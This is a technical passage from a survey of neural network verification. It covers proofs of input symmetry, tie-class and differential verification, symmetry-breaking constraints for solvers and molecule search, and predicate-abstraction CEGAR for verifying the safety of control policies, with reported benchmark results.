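Ten inputs have 10! reorderings, but a proof of exact symmetry needs only two queries. One checks the swap of the first two inputs, and the other checks the rotation that moves the last input to the front and shifts the rest along by one place. These two permutations generate all the others. Any two neighbors can be exchanged by rotating the list until they are at the front, swapping them and rotating back, and repeated exchanges of neighbors can produce any order.

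Suppose both queries succeed on a region D, and both permutations map D onto itself. The result then extends to any reordering π:

1. Write π as a sequence of swaps and cycles g₁, g₂, …, gₖ.
2. The points x, g₁x, g₂g₁x and so on all lie in D, because each step maps D onto itself.
3. The queries show that no step changes the output, so N(πx) = N(x).

Step 2 fails if D is not invariant. For example, if D contains only the point (1, 2, 3), the two queries compare the network's output there with its outputs at (2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 2), but not at (3, 2, 1). A box is invariant under all reorderings if every input has the same range, but the small box that a robustness query places around a photograph usually isn't.

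Trained networks are rarely exactly symmetric, so in practice δ is greater than zero and the differences add up. If each step changes the output by at most δ, then k steps can change it by up to kδ. The same bound holds for equivariance, because reordering a list of outputs doesn't change its largest error. Checking more permutations directly makes the sequences shorter. For ten inputs, the possibilities include:

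| Permutations checked | Queries | Steps needed, at most | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| one swap and the cycle | 2 | 135 | 135δ |
| all swaps of neighbors | 9 | 45 | 45δ |
| all swaps of two inputs | 45 | 9 | 9δ |
| every reordering | 3,628,799 | 1 | δ |

Sorting the list in nine passes takes 90 single-place rotations and at most 45 swaps, which gives the 135 steps. A shorter sequence may exist, but two queries would still be enough only if δ is very small compared with the differences that matter.

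Rotations by an arbitrary angle form a continuous group, which has infinitely many members but a finite basis. *Symmetry Discovery for Different Data Types* (2024) uses such a basis to measure how equivariant a trained network is without sampling the group's members. It evaluates the network and its gradients on training data, so the result covers only those points, not a whole region.

### Tie classes and two polytopes

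Mukhopadhyay and colleagues designed a method for answering the two-copy query without splitting cases. It calculates which values each layer can reach and which values are safe, then looks for a layer where everything reachable is safe.

The forward calculation describes a set of values by a center plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. For two inputs between 0 and 1, the combined list (x₁, x₂, x₂, x₁) for both copies is

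(½, ½, ½, ½) + a(½, 0, 0, ½) + b(0, ½, ½, 0)

so the relation between the copies is part of the description. Linear layers transform such a set exactly.

For ReLU layers, the method groups neurons whose inputs always have the same sign into *tie classes*. Two inputs have the same sign if both are always positive, if both are always negative, or if one is a fixed positive multiple of the other. A ReLU layer either passes on all the inputs in a class or sets them all to zero. The method gives each class its own copy of the multipliers a and b, lets them vary freely between −1 and 1, and applies the ReLU to the center. This gives an over-approximation without trying each combination of passed and zeroed classes.

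In the network for |x₁ − x₂|, the first neuron of one copy and the second neuron of the other both receive x₁ − x₂, so they form one tie class. The remaining two neurons receive x₂ − x₁ and form another. The over-approximation is crude, since it allows a ReLU to output −1, but tied neurons in this example always have equal values. Their values cancel in the difference between the copies, so the method proves exact symmetry without a split.

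A small change in one weight can break the ties. Suppose training had produced the weight 0.99 instead of 1 in the second neuron, so that it computes ReLU(x₂ − 0.99x₁). Swapping the inputs would then change the output by less than 0.01. But no two of the four neurons would still be tied, so the forward calculation would treat them as independent and bound the difference only by about 4.

The backward calculation starts from the safe outputs, which form a convex polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities. Going back through a linear layer is exact. Going back through a layer of m ReLUs could produce a different polytope for each of the 2ᵐ sign patterns, so the method keeps only two. One contains the safe points without negative values. The other covers some of the remaining safe points, and its form depends on whether the all-zero point is safe:

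- If it is safe, the method adds all points whose values stay below certain non-negative limits.
- If it isn't, the method takes the sign pattern of the reachable set's center and adds the safe points with that pattern.

In one example, the safe values after the ReLUs satisfy x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2 and 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, and the method sets the upper limits on x₁ and x₂ to 0.5. It therefore recognizes (−3, 0.4) as safe but misses (−3, 0.9), even though the ReLUs turn this point into (0, 0.9), which satisfies both inequalities. Leaving out safe points can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one. The method uses the second polytope only for the check at its own layer and carries only the first back to earlier layers, so there are never more than two polytopes.

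If the reachable set isn't inside the safe set at any layer, the method takes a point that violates the condition and searches backwards for inputs that lead close to it. It then runs the network on these inputs and returns "inconclusive" if none is a real counterexample.

### Proofs for hand-made networks only

The main tests used networks with n inputs and n outputs, where output i should be 1 if input i is the largest. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared their Python prototype with Marabou running on two copies of the network. For the first two rows of the table, they set the weights by hand so that the network compares its inputs in pairs. The second row tests a false property, that the outputs stay in place when the inputs rotate. The third row uses the full results in their 2021 preprint, and the last row covers networks that predict whether two craft will collide.

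| Networks | Queries | Tie-class method | Marabou on two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made, true property | 8 | 8 proofs | 1 proof, 7 timeouts |
| Hand-made, false property | 8 | 8 counterexamples | 8 counterexamples |
| Trained, largest input | 40 | 37 counterexamples, 3 inconclusive | 28 counterexamples, 2 proofs, 10 timeouts |
| Trained, two craft | 17 | 11 counterexamples, 6 inconclusive | 8 counterexamples, 9 timeouts |

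On the hand-made networks, the method proved symmetry in 0.07 to 2.3 seconds, while Marabou took 4.8 seconds on the smallest and reached its time limit of roughly 100 seconds or more on the others. The method was also better than Marabou at finding counterexamples in large trained networks, but it did not prove symmetry for any trained network. Marabou did so twice, both times for the smallest trained network, with tolerances of 0.7 and 0.9 on outputs that should be 0 or 1.

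Most of the trained networks were asymmetric, probably because the correct output jumps between 0 and 1 where two inputs are equal. A slight asymmetry in where the network places this jump can change an output by almost 1. Testing can easily miss the inputs where this happens. One four-input network passed on every test input at a tolerance of 0.9, yet both tools found a counterexample.

Testing can also succeed where the verifiers fail. On four of the collision queries, all with a tolerance of 0.9, the tie-class method was inconclusive and Marabou timed out. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that these networks may be symmetric, but one of them has a reported accuracy of 99.9%. If this figure is again the share of test inputs that satisfy the property, some test inputs already show that the network violates it.

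The tests on the networks with the most inputs checked only a cyclic shift of the inputs. Even a proof of exact symmetry under that shift would cover only the n rotations, which for ten inputs is 10 of the 3,628,800 possible orders. The two craft can be swapped in only one way, so a single query covers their whole symmetry group.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues propose refining the method with spurious counterexamples, by splitting ReLUs and adding safe regions. They did not implement this.

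### Tracking the difference directly

Differential verification was developed for comparing two networks on the same input, such as a network before and after pruning, which removes some of its neurons or weights. It bounds the difference between the networks layer by layer while also bounding each network separately. If u and v are the values in the two networks before a linear layer, the difference after it is

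(W₁u + b₁) − (W₂v + b₂) = W₁(u − v) + (W₁ − W₂)v + (b₁ − b₂)

If the earlier difference u − v is small and the weights are nearly equal, the new difference is small too, even if u and v have wide ranges. ReLUs keep the difference small, because ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) lies between 0 and p − q. For example, if p and q both range over [−1, 1] but never differ by more than 0.01, then ReLU(p) and ReLU(q) also differ by at most 0.01. Relaxing each ReLU with its own triangle would allow a difference of 0.5 even where p and q are both zero.

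Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, implemented this in a tool called VeryDiff. It represents the difference by a zonotope, which is the same kind of set that the tie-class method uses for reachable values. If a proof fails, VeryDiff halves the input region and tries again. They tested three properties:

- **ε-equivalence:** the outputs of the two networks differ by at most ε.
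- **Equality of the top class:** both networks give the highest score to the same class.
- **Confidence-based equivalence:** the top classes agree wherever the first network's confidence is at least a chosen threshold.

The preprint of *Revisiting Differential Verification* compares VeryDiff with and without the difference zonotope. For ε-equivalence, the zonotope raised the number of proofs from 23 to 352 on one set of MNIST queries, but only from 149 to 150 on ACAS Xu. For equality of the top class, it reduced the number of proofs from 1,433 to 1,401 on one MNIST set and from 895 to 885 on another, because computing the zonotope took time without helping.

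Without a confidence requirement, the first network may prefer its top class by a margin of almost zero. If the difference between the networks can change this margin by 0.3, the second network's margin could be about −0.3, so the bound on the difference doesn't prove that both networks choose the same class. Requiring a minimum confidence guarantees a larger margin. Networks usually compute confidence with the softmax function, which turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If the top class has a share of at least c, where c is 0.5 or more, its score exceeds every other score by at least ln(c/(1 − c)). For c = 0.9 this is about 2.2, so a change of 0.3 still leaves a margin of about 1.9.

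Teuber and colleagues tested confidence-based equivalence on pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. VeryDiff certified 77 queries, about 327% more than the 18 certified by α,β-CROWN. According to the preprint, the benchmark has 1,600 queries, so even VeryDiff certified only about 5% of them, although many of the others may be false. All tools ran on a single CPU thread, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it normally processes many branches at once on a GPU.

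Differential verification can be applied to symmetry by comparing N with N(σx), which is N with its first-layer weights rearranged. Corresponding neurons may then be in different positions in the two networks. In the network for |x₁ − x₂|, the swap turns the first neuron's weights from (1, −1) into (−1, 1), so the difference between the first neurons can be as large as 1. Exchanging the two hidden neurons of the second copy, which doesn't affect its output, makes the copies identical and the difference zero. A tool would therefore have to match the neurons first, and in a trained network the match would only be approximate. Teuber and colleagues tested only pairs of different networks on the same input, so it remains an open question how well this would work for symmetry.

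The choice of property also affects the generator argument. Equality of the top class carries over from one step to the next without loss, unlike a numerical tolerance, but differential verification doesn't help to prove it. Confidence-based equivalence doesn't carry over, because N may be confident at x but less confident at g₁x. The first query then guarantees the same top class at x and g₁x, but the next query guarantees nothing about g₂g₁x.

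## Checking one representative of each set of symmetric inputs

Once someone has shown that a network treats symmetric inputs alike, a verifier needs to check only one representative from each orbit, as in the earlier example of |x|.

### The rule and its proof

Let G be a group of transformations of the input. The rule applies if three things hold for every g in G and every input x in the region:

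- N(gx) = N(x), so the network is invariant.
- gx satisfies P exactly when x does.
- N(gx) satisfies Q exactly when N(x) does.

The third condition follows from the first if the network is invariant. For an equivariant network, the first condition is instead that the output changes to match the change in the input, and the third condition needs a separate check.

Let R be any set that contains at least one member of every orbit in the region. Then the query has a counterexample exactly when R contains one:

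1. Suppose x is a counterexample anywhere in the region.
2. R contains some member gx of its orbit.
3. By the second condition, gx satisfies P.
4. By the third condition, N(gx) satisfies Q, so gx is a counterexample too.

The other direction is immediate, because a counterexample in R is a counterexample to the original query.

Checking only representatives can miss a fault if the input region or output condition is not symmetric. The function |x| is invariant under a change of sign, but the region −3 ≤ x ≤ 1 is not. Checking only x ≥ 0 in that region gives a maximum of 1, although x = −3 gives 3. A network that copies two inputs to two outputs is equivariant under swaps, but the condition y₁ > y₂ changes when the outputs are swapped. Checking only inputs with x₁ ≤ x₂ finds none that satisfy this condition, although (1, 0) does.

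If a trained network is only approximately symmetric, the verifier has to prove a stricter threshold on R. Suppose each swap of two neighboring inputs changes the output by at most δ. Sorting five inputs takes at most ten such swaps, so a proof that the output stays below c − 10δ on sorted inputs shows that it stays below c on all inputs, sorted or not.

### Lexicographic constraints

Crawford, Ginsberg and colleagues (1996), in *Symmetry-Breaking Predicates for Search Problems*, introduced a general way to choose the representatives. It compares lists as a dictionary compares words, by the first entry, then by the second if the first entries are equal, and so on. The smallest list in each orbit is the representative. As Walsh writes it, the solver adds one constraint for every symmetry σ:

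(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ σ(x₁, …, xₙ) in lexicographic order

A finite orbit always has exactly one smallest list, so these constraints lose no orbit and leave no copies.

For a network that is invariant under every reordering of its n inputs, the recipe gives a constraint for each of the n! orders, but n − 1 of them are enough. These are the constraints xᵢ ≤ xᵢ₊₁, which come from swapping two neighbors, and any sorted list satisfies all the others. If each interchangeable item consists of several numbers, such as the coordinates of a point in a 3D scan, it is enough to compare neighboring items lexicographically.

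The constraints have to match the network's proven symmetry. Suppose a network with three inputs is invariant only under rotations of the input list. The orbit of (1, 3, 2) is then (1, 3, 2), (3, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 3), none of which is sorted. Requiring x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃ would remove the whole orbit, along with any counterexample in it. The lexicographic constraints for the two rotations would keep (1, 3, 2).

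The choice of representative also affects the search, because it may conflict with the order in which the solver explores cases. Walsh gives an example from a puzzle about patterns on a square grid, which has eight rotations and reflections. On an 8 × 8 grid, the solver backtracked about 5.9 million times without symmetry breaking and 2.0 million times when it kept the lexicographically smallest pattern. Keeping the largest pattern in another order, based on Gray codes, reduced this to 1.1 million, which was the best result but still less than an eightfold reduction from 5.9 million.

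### What a solver can detect on its own

Symmetry is common enough in integer programs that general solvers look for it automatically. *When GNNs Meet Symmetry in ILPs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 32% of the problems in MIPLIB, a widely used collection of real-world problems, have some symmetry.

The open-source solver SCIP builds a graph with nodes for the variables and constraints. Colors record the variables' types and bounds, and the coefficients that connect them to the constraints. An external program then looks for symmetries of the problem by searching for ways to rearrange the graph that leave all its connections and colors unchanged.

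This method finds only symmetries of the formulas, and a network can be symmetric without having symmetric formulas. In ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), exchanging the inputs and the two neurons reproduces the same formula, so the solver can find the symmetry. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network

2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

computes the same function, |x₁ − x₂|. But exchanging its inputs produces a neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁) that the original doesn't have, so the solver finds nothing. A network that learned its symmetry from data is likely to be of this kind. Someone would have to prove the invariance separately and add the ordering constraints by hand.

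Many of the inequalities in SCIP apply only to variables that are 0 or 1, whereas most network inputs are continuous. SST cuts work for both. The method chooses a "leader" variable, requires it to be at least as large as every other variable in its orbit, and then repeats this using only the symmetries that leave the leader in place. With five interchangeable inputs, x₁ must be at least as large as the other four, x₂ at least as large as the remaining three, and so on, which puts the inputs in descending order. By default, SCIP adds no SST cuts and instead uses methods that adapt the order to its branching decisions.

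### Five inputs in any order

If a network has five inputs between 0 and 1 and its output doesn't depend on their order, requiring x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃ ≤ x₄ ≤ x₅ leaves 1/120 of the input cube's volume, because there are 5! = 120 orders. A verifier that computes its bounds from boxes may still gain nothing. The points (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) both satisfy the ordering, so the smallest box around the ordered region is the whole cube, and the bounds stay the same.

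To benefit, the verifier has to use the ordering itself. Suppose the network adds up the ten differences |xᵢ − xⱼ|, with two ReLUs for each. Over the cube, all 20 neurons are unstable. Interval bounds put the output at 20 or less and linear bounds at 10 or less, while the true maximum is 6. The ordering determines the sign of every difference, so no neuron needs a split, and the output is

−4x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₄ + 4x₅

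The maximum of this expression is 6, even over the whole cube. Linear bound propagation could include the four ordering constraints through multipliers, as α,β-CROWN does with the signs of split neurons.

Few networks would gain this much, because the neurons here compare inputs whose order the constraints fix. Suppose the first layer instead had a neuron ReLU(xᵢ − ½) for each of the five inputs. All five neurons would stay unstable, and the ordering would only link their signs, so that if x₃ is above ½, x₄ and x₅ are too. The number of possible sign patterns would fall from 32 to 6, a factor of about 5 instead of 120.

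A verifier that works only with boxes can cut each input's range into k equal pieces, which splits the region into k⁵ small boxes. Reordering the inputs turns one small box into another, so the verifier needs to check only the boxes whose pieces are in ascending order.

| Pieces per input | All boxes | Boxes to check | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 32 | 6 | 5 times |
| 4 | 1,024 | 56 | 18 times |
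| 10 | 100,000 | 2,002 | 50 times |
| 100 | 10 billion | 92 million | 109 times |

The reduction approaches a factor of 120 only when the boxes are very small. If a verifier can answer the query with a few large boxes, using symmetry reduces the work only slightly.

### Robustness around one point

A local robustness query usually has no symmetry to break, even if the network is symmetric, because reordering the coordinates moves the box of allowed inputs. Suppose the box is centered at (0.5, 0.4) and each coordinate may change by 0.1. If (0.6, 0.3) is a counterexample, its symmetric copy (0.3, 0.6) lies outside the box. Adding the constraint x₁ ≤ x₂ would then exclude the counterexample without checking its copy, so the verifier could miss the fault.

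Renaming the inputs so that the center is in ascending order makes the ordering constraint safe, because sorting a point's coordinates never increases its largest coordinate difference from a sorted center. But the constraint then removes points only if the ranges of two inputs overlap. Around (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9) with changes of up to 0.05, it removes nothing because every point is already in order. The query is symmetric only under reorderings that leave the center unchanged. For example, if three of the center's coordinates are equal, those three can be reordered in six ways.

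*Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checks whether adding or removing a limited number of edges in a fixed graph can change a graph network's answer. Here too, renumbering the nodes maps the region of allowed graphs onto itself only if it maps the fixed graph onto itself, as exchanging the hydrogen atoms in methane does. The paper uses the limit on changes, rather than symmetry, to tighten the bounds. In its small example, a node may gain or lose at most three neighbors, which narrows the node's range from [−9, 9] to [−4, 9]. With such bounds, SCIP solved 266 more graph classification queries.

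Symmetry extends a completed robustness proof to other inputs. If every input in a set B gets the same label and the network is invariant under g, then every input in the transformed set gB also gets that label. For a network that is invariant under all reorderings of its inputs, a proof for one box around a list of five different numbers covers all 120 reorderings of that box.

Applying a symmetry to a point also transforms the perturbation set around it. Reordering the coordinates turns a box of side 2δ into another upright box of the same size, but rotating a square by 45° turns it into a diamond. If a proof covers changes of up to 0.1 in each coordinate of a point in the plane, then after a 45° rotation it covers a diamond around the rotated point. The largest upright square centred on that point and inside the diamond allows changes of only about 0.07 in each coordinate. A disc centred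 on the point keeps its shape because rotation preserves straight-line distance.

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, turn this observation into a definition of robustness. They measure the distance between two inputs after aligning them as well as the symmetries allow:

d̂(x, x′) = min d(x, gx′) over all g in G

If G preserves the original distance d, an ordinary robustness proof for an equivariant model holds for every input within the same radius under d̂. For graphs, a proof against changing up to k entries of the table of edges becomes a proof about graph edit distance, the number of edge additions and deletions needed to make two graphs identical apart from their node numbering. In one illustration, two tables differ by several edge additions and deletions but describe the same graph with different node numbers.

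Comparing an equivariant model's outputs requires undoing the transformation first. If a drone's camera image rotates, for example, the predicted path should rotate with it. The task itself must also have the symmetry. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that a distance that ignores rotation cannot distinguish a handwritten 6 from a 9.

Proof transfer extends a finished proof to more inputs, but it doesn't make that proof faster to compute. It saves computation only if someone would otherwise have verified the symmetric copies separately.

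### Designing a molecule without duplicates

When a query covers all graphs of a given size, every renumbering of the nodes leaves its input region unchanged. *Optimizing over trained GNNs via symmetry breaking* studies a search over this kind of region, in which a solver chooses the atoms and bonds of a molecule to find the lowest value that a trained graph network can predict. Proving that no molecule has a lower predicted value amounts to answering a verification query about all of them.

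The solver treats each of the up to N! ways to number a molecule's N atoms as a separate candidate. Three kinds of constraints remove most of these duplicates:

- **S1:** Every atom except atom 0 has a bond to an atom with a lower number.
- **S2:** Atom 0 has the smallest feature code, a number computed from properties such as the element and the number of hydrogen atoms attached.
- **S3:** From atom 1 onwards, the atoms' lists of neighbors are in lexicographic order. When comparing two consecutive atoms, the constraint ignores a bond between them.

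To state S3 as a linear inequality, the solver gives neighbor u the weight 2ᴺ⁻ᵘ⁻¹ and adds up the weights of each atom's neighbors. With six atoms, an atom with neighbors 0 and 1 has a total of 32 + 16 = 48, and an atom with neighbors 0 and 2 has a total of 32 + 8 = 40. Atoms with larger totals come earlier in the order, so the totals must never increase from one atom to the next.

In one graph with six distinguishable nodes, S1 alone reduces the 720 numberings to 636. S2 fixes node 0, which leaves 120, and S3 leaves four, so the constraints still allow a few copies of the same graph.

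These constraints could still be unsound in combination, as the two constraints on the golf schedule were. The paper rules this out by constructing a numbering that satisfies all of them for every connected graph. The construction gives number 0 to a node with the smallest feature code, which satisfies S2. At each later step, it ranks the unnumbered nodes by their numbered neighbors and uses the ranks as temporary numbers. The next number goes to the node whose neighbor list comes first under these temporary numbers. The paper proves that the resulting numbering satisfies S3, and that for connected graphs, any numbering that satisfies S3 also satisfies S1.

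The temporary numbers are necessary. In the six-node example, three nodes tie for number 2 if the construction looks only at neighbors that already have numbers. Choosing the wrong one can put the neighbor list 0, 1, 5 before 0, 1, 4, which violates S3.

The first experiment counted feasible structures with Gurobi, using rules taken from QM7, a dataset of small molecules. For five atoms, Gurobi found 67,020 solutions with S1 alone and 3,003 with all three constraints. For six atoms, the count with S1 alone didn't finish in 48 hours, while the count with all three constraints was 50,951.

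The optimization tests used five trained networks with ten random seeds each, for a total of 50 runs per molecule size. Each run was limited to ten hours. The table gives the QM7 results for the faster of two ways of encoding the network. The baseline already includes S1, and the mean times cover successful runs only.

| Atoms | Solved with S1 only | Solved with S1–S3 | Mean time, S1 only | Mean time, S1–S3 |
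|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 514 s | 114 s |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 6,369 s | 501 s |
| 6 | 10 | 47 | 21,484 s | 4,700 s |
| 7 | 0 | 49 | – | 10,802 s |
| 8 | 0 | 12 | – | 6,606 s |

The mean for eight atoms is lower than for seven only because most of the runs failed. On QM9, a larger dataset, the number of solved runs rose from 29 to 50 for six atoms, from 1 to 49 for seven and from 0 to 29 for eight.

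The row for five atoms is the most informative for verification because all runs finished, with and without the extra constraints. With the constraints, the mean time until the solver found the best molecule fell from 729 to 205 seconds. The remaining time, which it spent proving that no better molecule existed, fell from about 5,640 to 296 seconds. The constraints therefore sped up the proof far more than the search for the molecule, as one would expect if symmetry mainly makes the solver explore copies of regions without solutions.

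Gurobi's own symmetry handling had not closed this gap. The paper explains that the solver is given only an integer program, not the molecule, and has to search for symmetries among all its variables, about a thousand for four atoms. The baseline may also hide the symmetry, since S1 refers to the atoms' numbers. Renumbering the atoms then changes the formulas, so a solver that looks for symmetries of the formulas can no longer detect the symmetry.

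### Symmetric time steps in planning

Some problems contain several copies of the same network but are not symmetric as a whole. *Theoretical and Experimental Results for Planning with Learned Binarized Neural Network Transition* (Say, Devriendt and colleagues, 2020) uses a binarized network that predicts how an action changes the state of a system. To find a plan, the solver connects one copy of the network per time step and looks for actions that lead from a given starting state to a goal.

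All the copies have the same weights, but swapping two steps can make a valid plan invalid, since a robot, for example, may have to open a door before driving through it. Say and colleagues therefore warn that ordinary symmetry-breaking constraints would be unsound here. Only the part of the problem between the start and the goal has the same form at every step.

Their method instead copies what the solver learns about some time steps to others. When the search fails, the solver records a nogood, the equivalent of a conflict in verification. Suppose it learns from the network alone that an action cannot be on in step 2 if both the action and a certain state variable were off in step 1. The same must hold for steps 2 and 3, and for steps 3 and 4. A nogood that relied on the start or the goal could be false at other steps, so the solver marks the constraints and tracks which ones it used. The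 solver reuses these nogoods within a single query, unlike the conflicts that Elsaleh and colleagues reuse, which carry over from one query to another.

Say and colleagues tested two versions on 21 problems with long plans and a one-hour limit. One version adds every shifted copy, and the other adds a copy only if it immediately leads to a deduction or a contradiction. Both generally outperformed the same solver without copying, sometimes by up to three orders of magnitude. The selective version solved the most problems, although adding every copy was usually slightly faster. The solver was already strong without copying. It had solved all 27 earlier benchmark problems in under 1,000 seconds, while a leading integer-programming solver had solved 19 within an hour. Say and colleagues call the results preliminary and less clear-cut than their others, and they leave open how the speedup depends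 on the number of copied nogoods.

### Few verifiers use input symmetry

Neither of these experiments checks a safety property of a trained network, and verifiers that check one representative per orbit still seem to be rare. Recent research on symmetry in solvers has mostly had other goals. Chen and colleagues help graph networks predict solutions to symmetric integer programs. *Mathematical Programming Models for Exact and Interpretable Formulation of Neural Networks* (2025) orders the channels of a convolutional layer to break a symmetry of the weights, not the inputs. The main published verification methods don't mention input symmetry, but a verifier could still use it in a minor, unreported preprocessing step.

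## Networks that control a system over many steps

A verification query covers one evaluation of a network. When the network controls a vehicle, each output affects the next input, and a series of correct outputs can still end in an accident. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and its network brakes fully whenever an obstacle is less than 30 m away. A verifier can prove that the network does this for every input, but the car needs 40 m to stop, so it can still hit the obstacle.

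*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls a property step-wise if it concerns single decisions. A multi-step property concerns whole trajectories. For example, it may require that no run from a given set of start states reaches an unsafe state. To prove a multi-step property, a verifier needs a model of how the system responds to the network's commands.

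The most direct method, bounded model checking, connects one copy of the network per time step. If each copy has 20 unstable neurons, ten steps give up to 2²⁰⁰ cases, and the proof covers only those ten steps. Another method over-approximates the set of states the system can reach after each step, as Xiang and Shao did for their cruise control system with a reduced controller. Marzari and colleagues note that the error of such methods grows with the number of steps.

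A proof can cover any number of steps by using an invariant set, a set of states that includes every start state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave in a single step. Finding one is hard. Control theory describes such sets with functions called barrier certificates, but if a neural network learns the certificate, that network must be verified too. Policy predicate abstraction and symmetry abstraction look for an invariant set by grouping the system's states instead of simplifying the network.

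### Grouping states by predicates

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann introduced policy predicate abstraction in 2022, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in every state, and here it chooses the action that a neural network scores highest. The state consists of bounded integers, such as the positions of blocks on a table. A predicate is a linear condition on these integers, such as x ≥ 4. The abstraction groups two states together if every predicate has the same truth value in both.

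The abstraction has a transition from group A to group B under an action if there is a state s such that:

- s is in A and the action is possible in s
- the action leads from s to a state in B
- the network gives this action the highest score in s

This is an ordinary verification query, with the first two conditions as P and the third as Q. The method passes it to an SMT solver, which decides whether a mixture of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Each query contains only one copy of the network, however long the trajectories are. To save time, the method can over-approximate the query by letting the integers take fractional values, then run Marabou on the over-approximated query.

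The policy is safe if no chain of transitions leads from a group containing a start state to a group containing an unsafe state. The groups reachable from the start states' groups then form an invariant set. With k predicates there are up to 2ᵏ groups, but the method builds only those reachable under the policy.

In the 2022 version, people supplied the predicates by hand. Too few predicates made each query slow because the groups covered large input regions, while too many produced a huge number of groups. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the choice with CEGAR in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023).

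### Two reasons why an unsafe path can be false

A robot in a corridor illustrates the loop. The corridor has cells 0 to 5, the robot starts in cell 0, and cells 4 and 5 are unsafe. The action "go" moves the robot two cells forward and is possible in cells 0 to 3, while "stay" leaves it in place. The network chooses "go" in cells 0, 1 and 3 and "stay" elsewhere, so the robot moves to cell 2 and remains there. The loop starts without predicates.

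| Round | Predicates | Groups of cells | Unsafe path found | Why it is spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0–5 | no action needed | cell 0 is not unsafe |
| 2 | x ≥ 4 | 0–3, 4–5 | go | "go" leads from cell 0 only to cell 2 |
| 3 | x ≥ 4, x ≥ 2 | 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 | go, go | the network stays in cell 2 |
| 4 | also x < 3, x < 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4–5 | none | – |

The path in round 2 exists because the network chooses "go" in cell 3, which shares a group with cell 0. The transitions make this path false, since one "go" from the start does not reach an unsafe cell, whatever the network does. The repair finds the condition that must hold before the action for x ≥ 4 to hold after it. Since "go" adds 2, this condition is x + 2 ≥ 4, or x ≥ 2, which becomes a new predicate. For longer paths, the method traces the condition back through every action.

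In round 3, the robot could move from 0 to 2 to 4, so the transitions permit the path. The network's decision rules it out. The abstraction has the second transition only because the network chooses "go" in cell 3. Vinzent and colleagues call cell 3 the witness and offer two repairs:

- **Witness splitting** adds predicates that separate the state on the path from the witness. Here that is x < 3, and tracing it back through "go" gives x < 1.
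- **Concretization exclusion** separates the state on the path from every other state, with two conditions for each variable.

With one variable, both repairs divide the corridor in the same way. If a state has ten variables and differs from the witness in only one, witness splitting starts with one new condition, while concretization exclusion starts with 20.

After either kind of repair, the loop starts again. In round 4, the robot can reach only the groups {0} and {2}, which form the invariant set. If the network had chosen "stay" in cell 3 as well, the proof would have succeeded in round 2, because the abstraction leaves out actions that the network never chooses.

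Each round tests only one concrete run for an abstract path, although a run from another start state might follow that path. An exact test would need a copy of the network for every step. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop still always reaches the right answer, because every refinement separates at least two states that shared a group and the number of states is finite. In the worst case, though, every state ends up in its own group, as almost happens in the corridor.

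### Blocks, sliding tiles and trucks

The tests used three planning domains. In Blocksworld, a policy restacks blocks and must not leave too many on the table. In the 8-puzzle, certain tile positions are unsafe. In Transport, a truck delivers packages across a bridge with limited capacity. Moving a block or tile can fail, which raises the cost of the move, and some policies took these costs into account. Each policy had two hidden layers. The table shows the results with witness splitting and a limit of 12 hours (43,200 seconds).

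| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 per layer | 64 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, costs ignored | safe, 9 s | safe, 13 s | safe, 82 s |
| 6 blocks, costs ignored | safe, 255 s | safe, 281 s | safe, 5,934 s |
| 8 blocks, costs ignored | safe, 29,156 s | timeout | timeout |
| 8-puzzle, costs ignored | unsafe, 281 s | safe, 39,868 s | safe, 42,286 s |
| 4 blocks, with costs | safe, 370 s | safe, 604 s | safe, 25,082 s |
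| 6 blocks, with costs | safe, 2,413 s | safe, 1,324 s | timeout |
| 8 blocks, with costs | unsafe, 169 s | timeout | timeout |
| 8-puzzle, with costs | unsafe, 8,039 s | timeout | timeout |
| Transport | unsafe, 1.3 s | unsafe, 64 s | unsafe, 1.4 s |

The loop settled 20 of 27 problems and proved 14 policies safe. The baselines were bounded model checking and several other methods in nuXmv, a general model checker that received the network as a set of constraints. None of them proved any policy safe, but they found all six unsafe policies. The unsafe paths have only one to four actions, which suits bounded model checking. On three of the unsafe policies, the fastest baseline was 10 to 22 times faster than the loop. On Transport, the loop was 11 to 189 times faster than the best baseline.

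These results show that a general tool like nuXmv, which has no special support for networks, is not enough for the proofs. They do not show how the loop compares with other verifiers designed for networks. The policies are also small, with at most 128 hidden neurons, and the times rise steeply with the number of blocks.

Witness splitting solved three more problems than concretization exclusion. Searching first among the groups that look closest to an unsafe state had a larger effect, since the loop solved seven fewer problems without it. In most domains, most refinements repaired transitions, probably because the loop starts with no predicates and must first build a basic description of the system. In Transport, almost all refinements repaired decisions.

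*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists the main restrictions of the 2022 method. The method needs access to the network's weights, a formal model of the problem and handmade predicates, and most of its optimizations assume ReLU. The CEGAR loop removes the need for handmade predicates, but the other restrictions remain.

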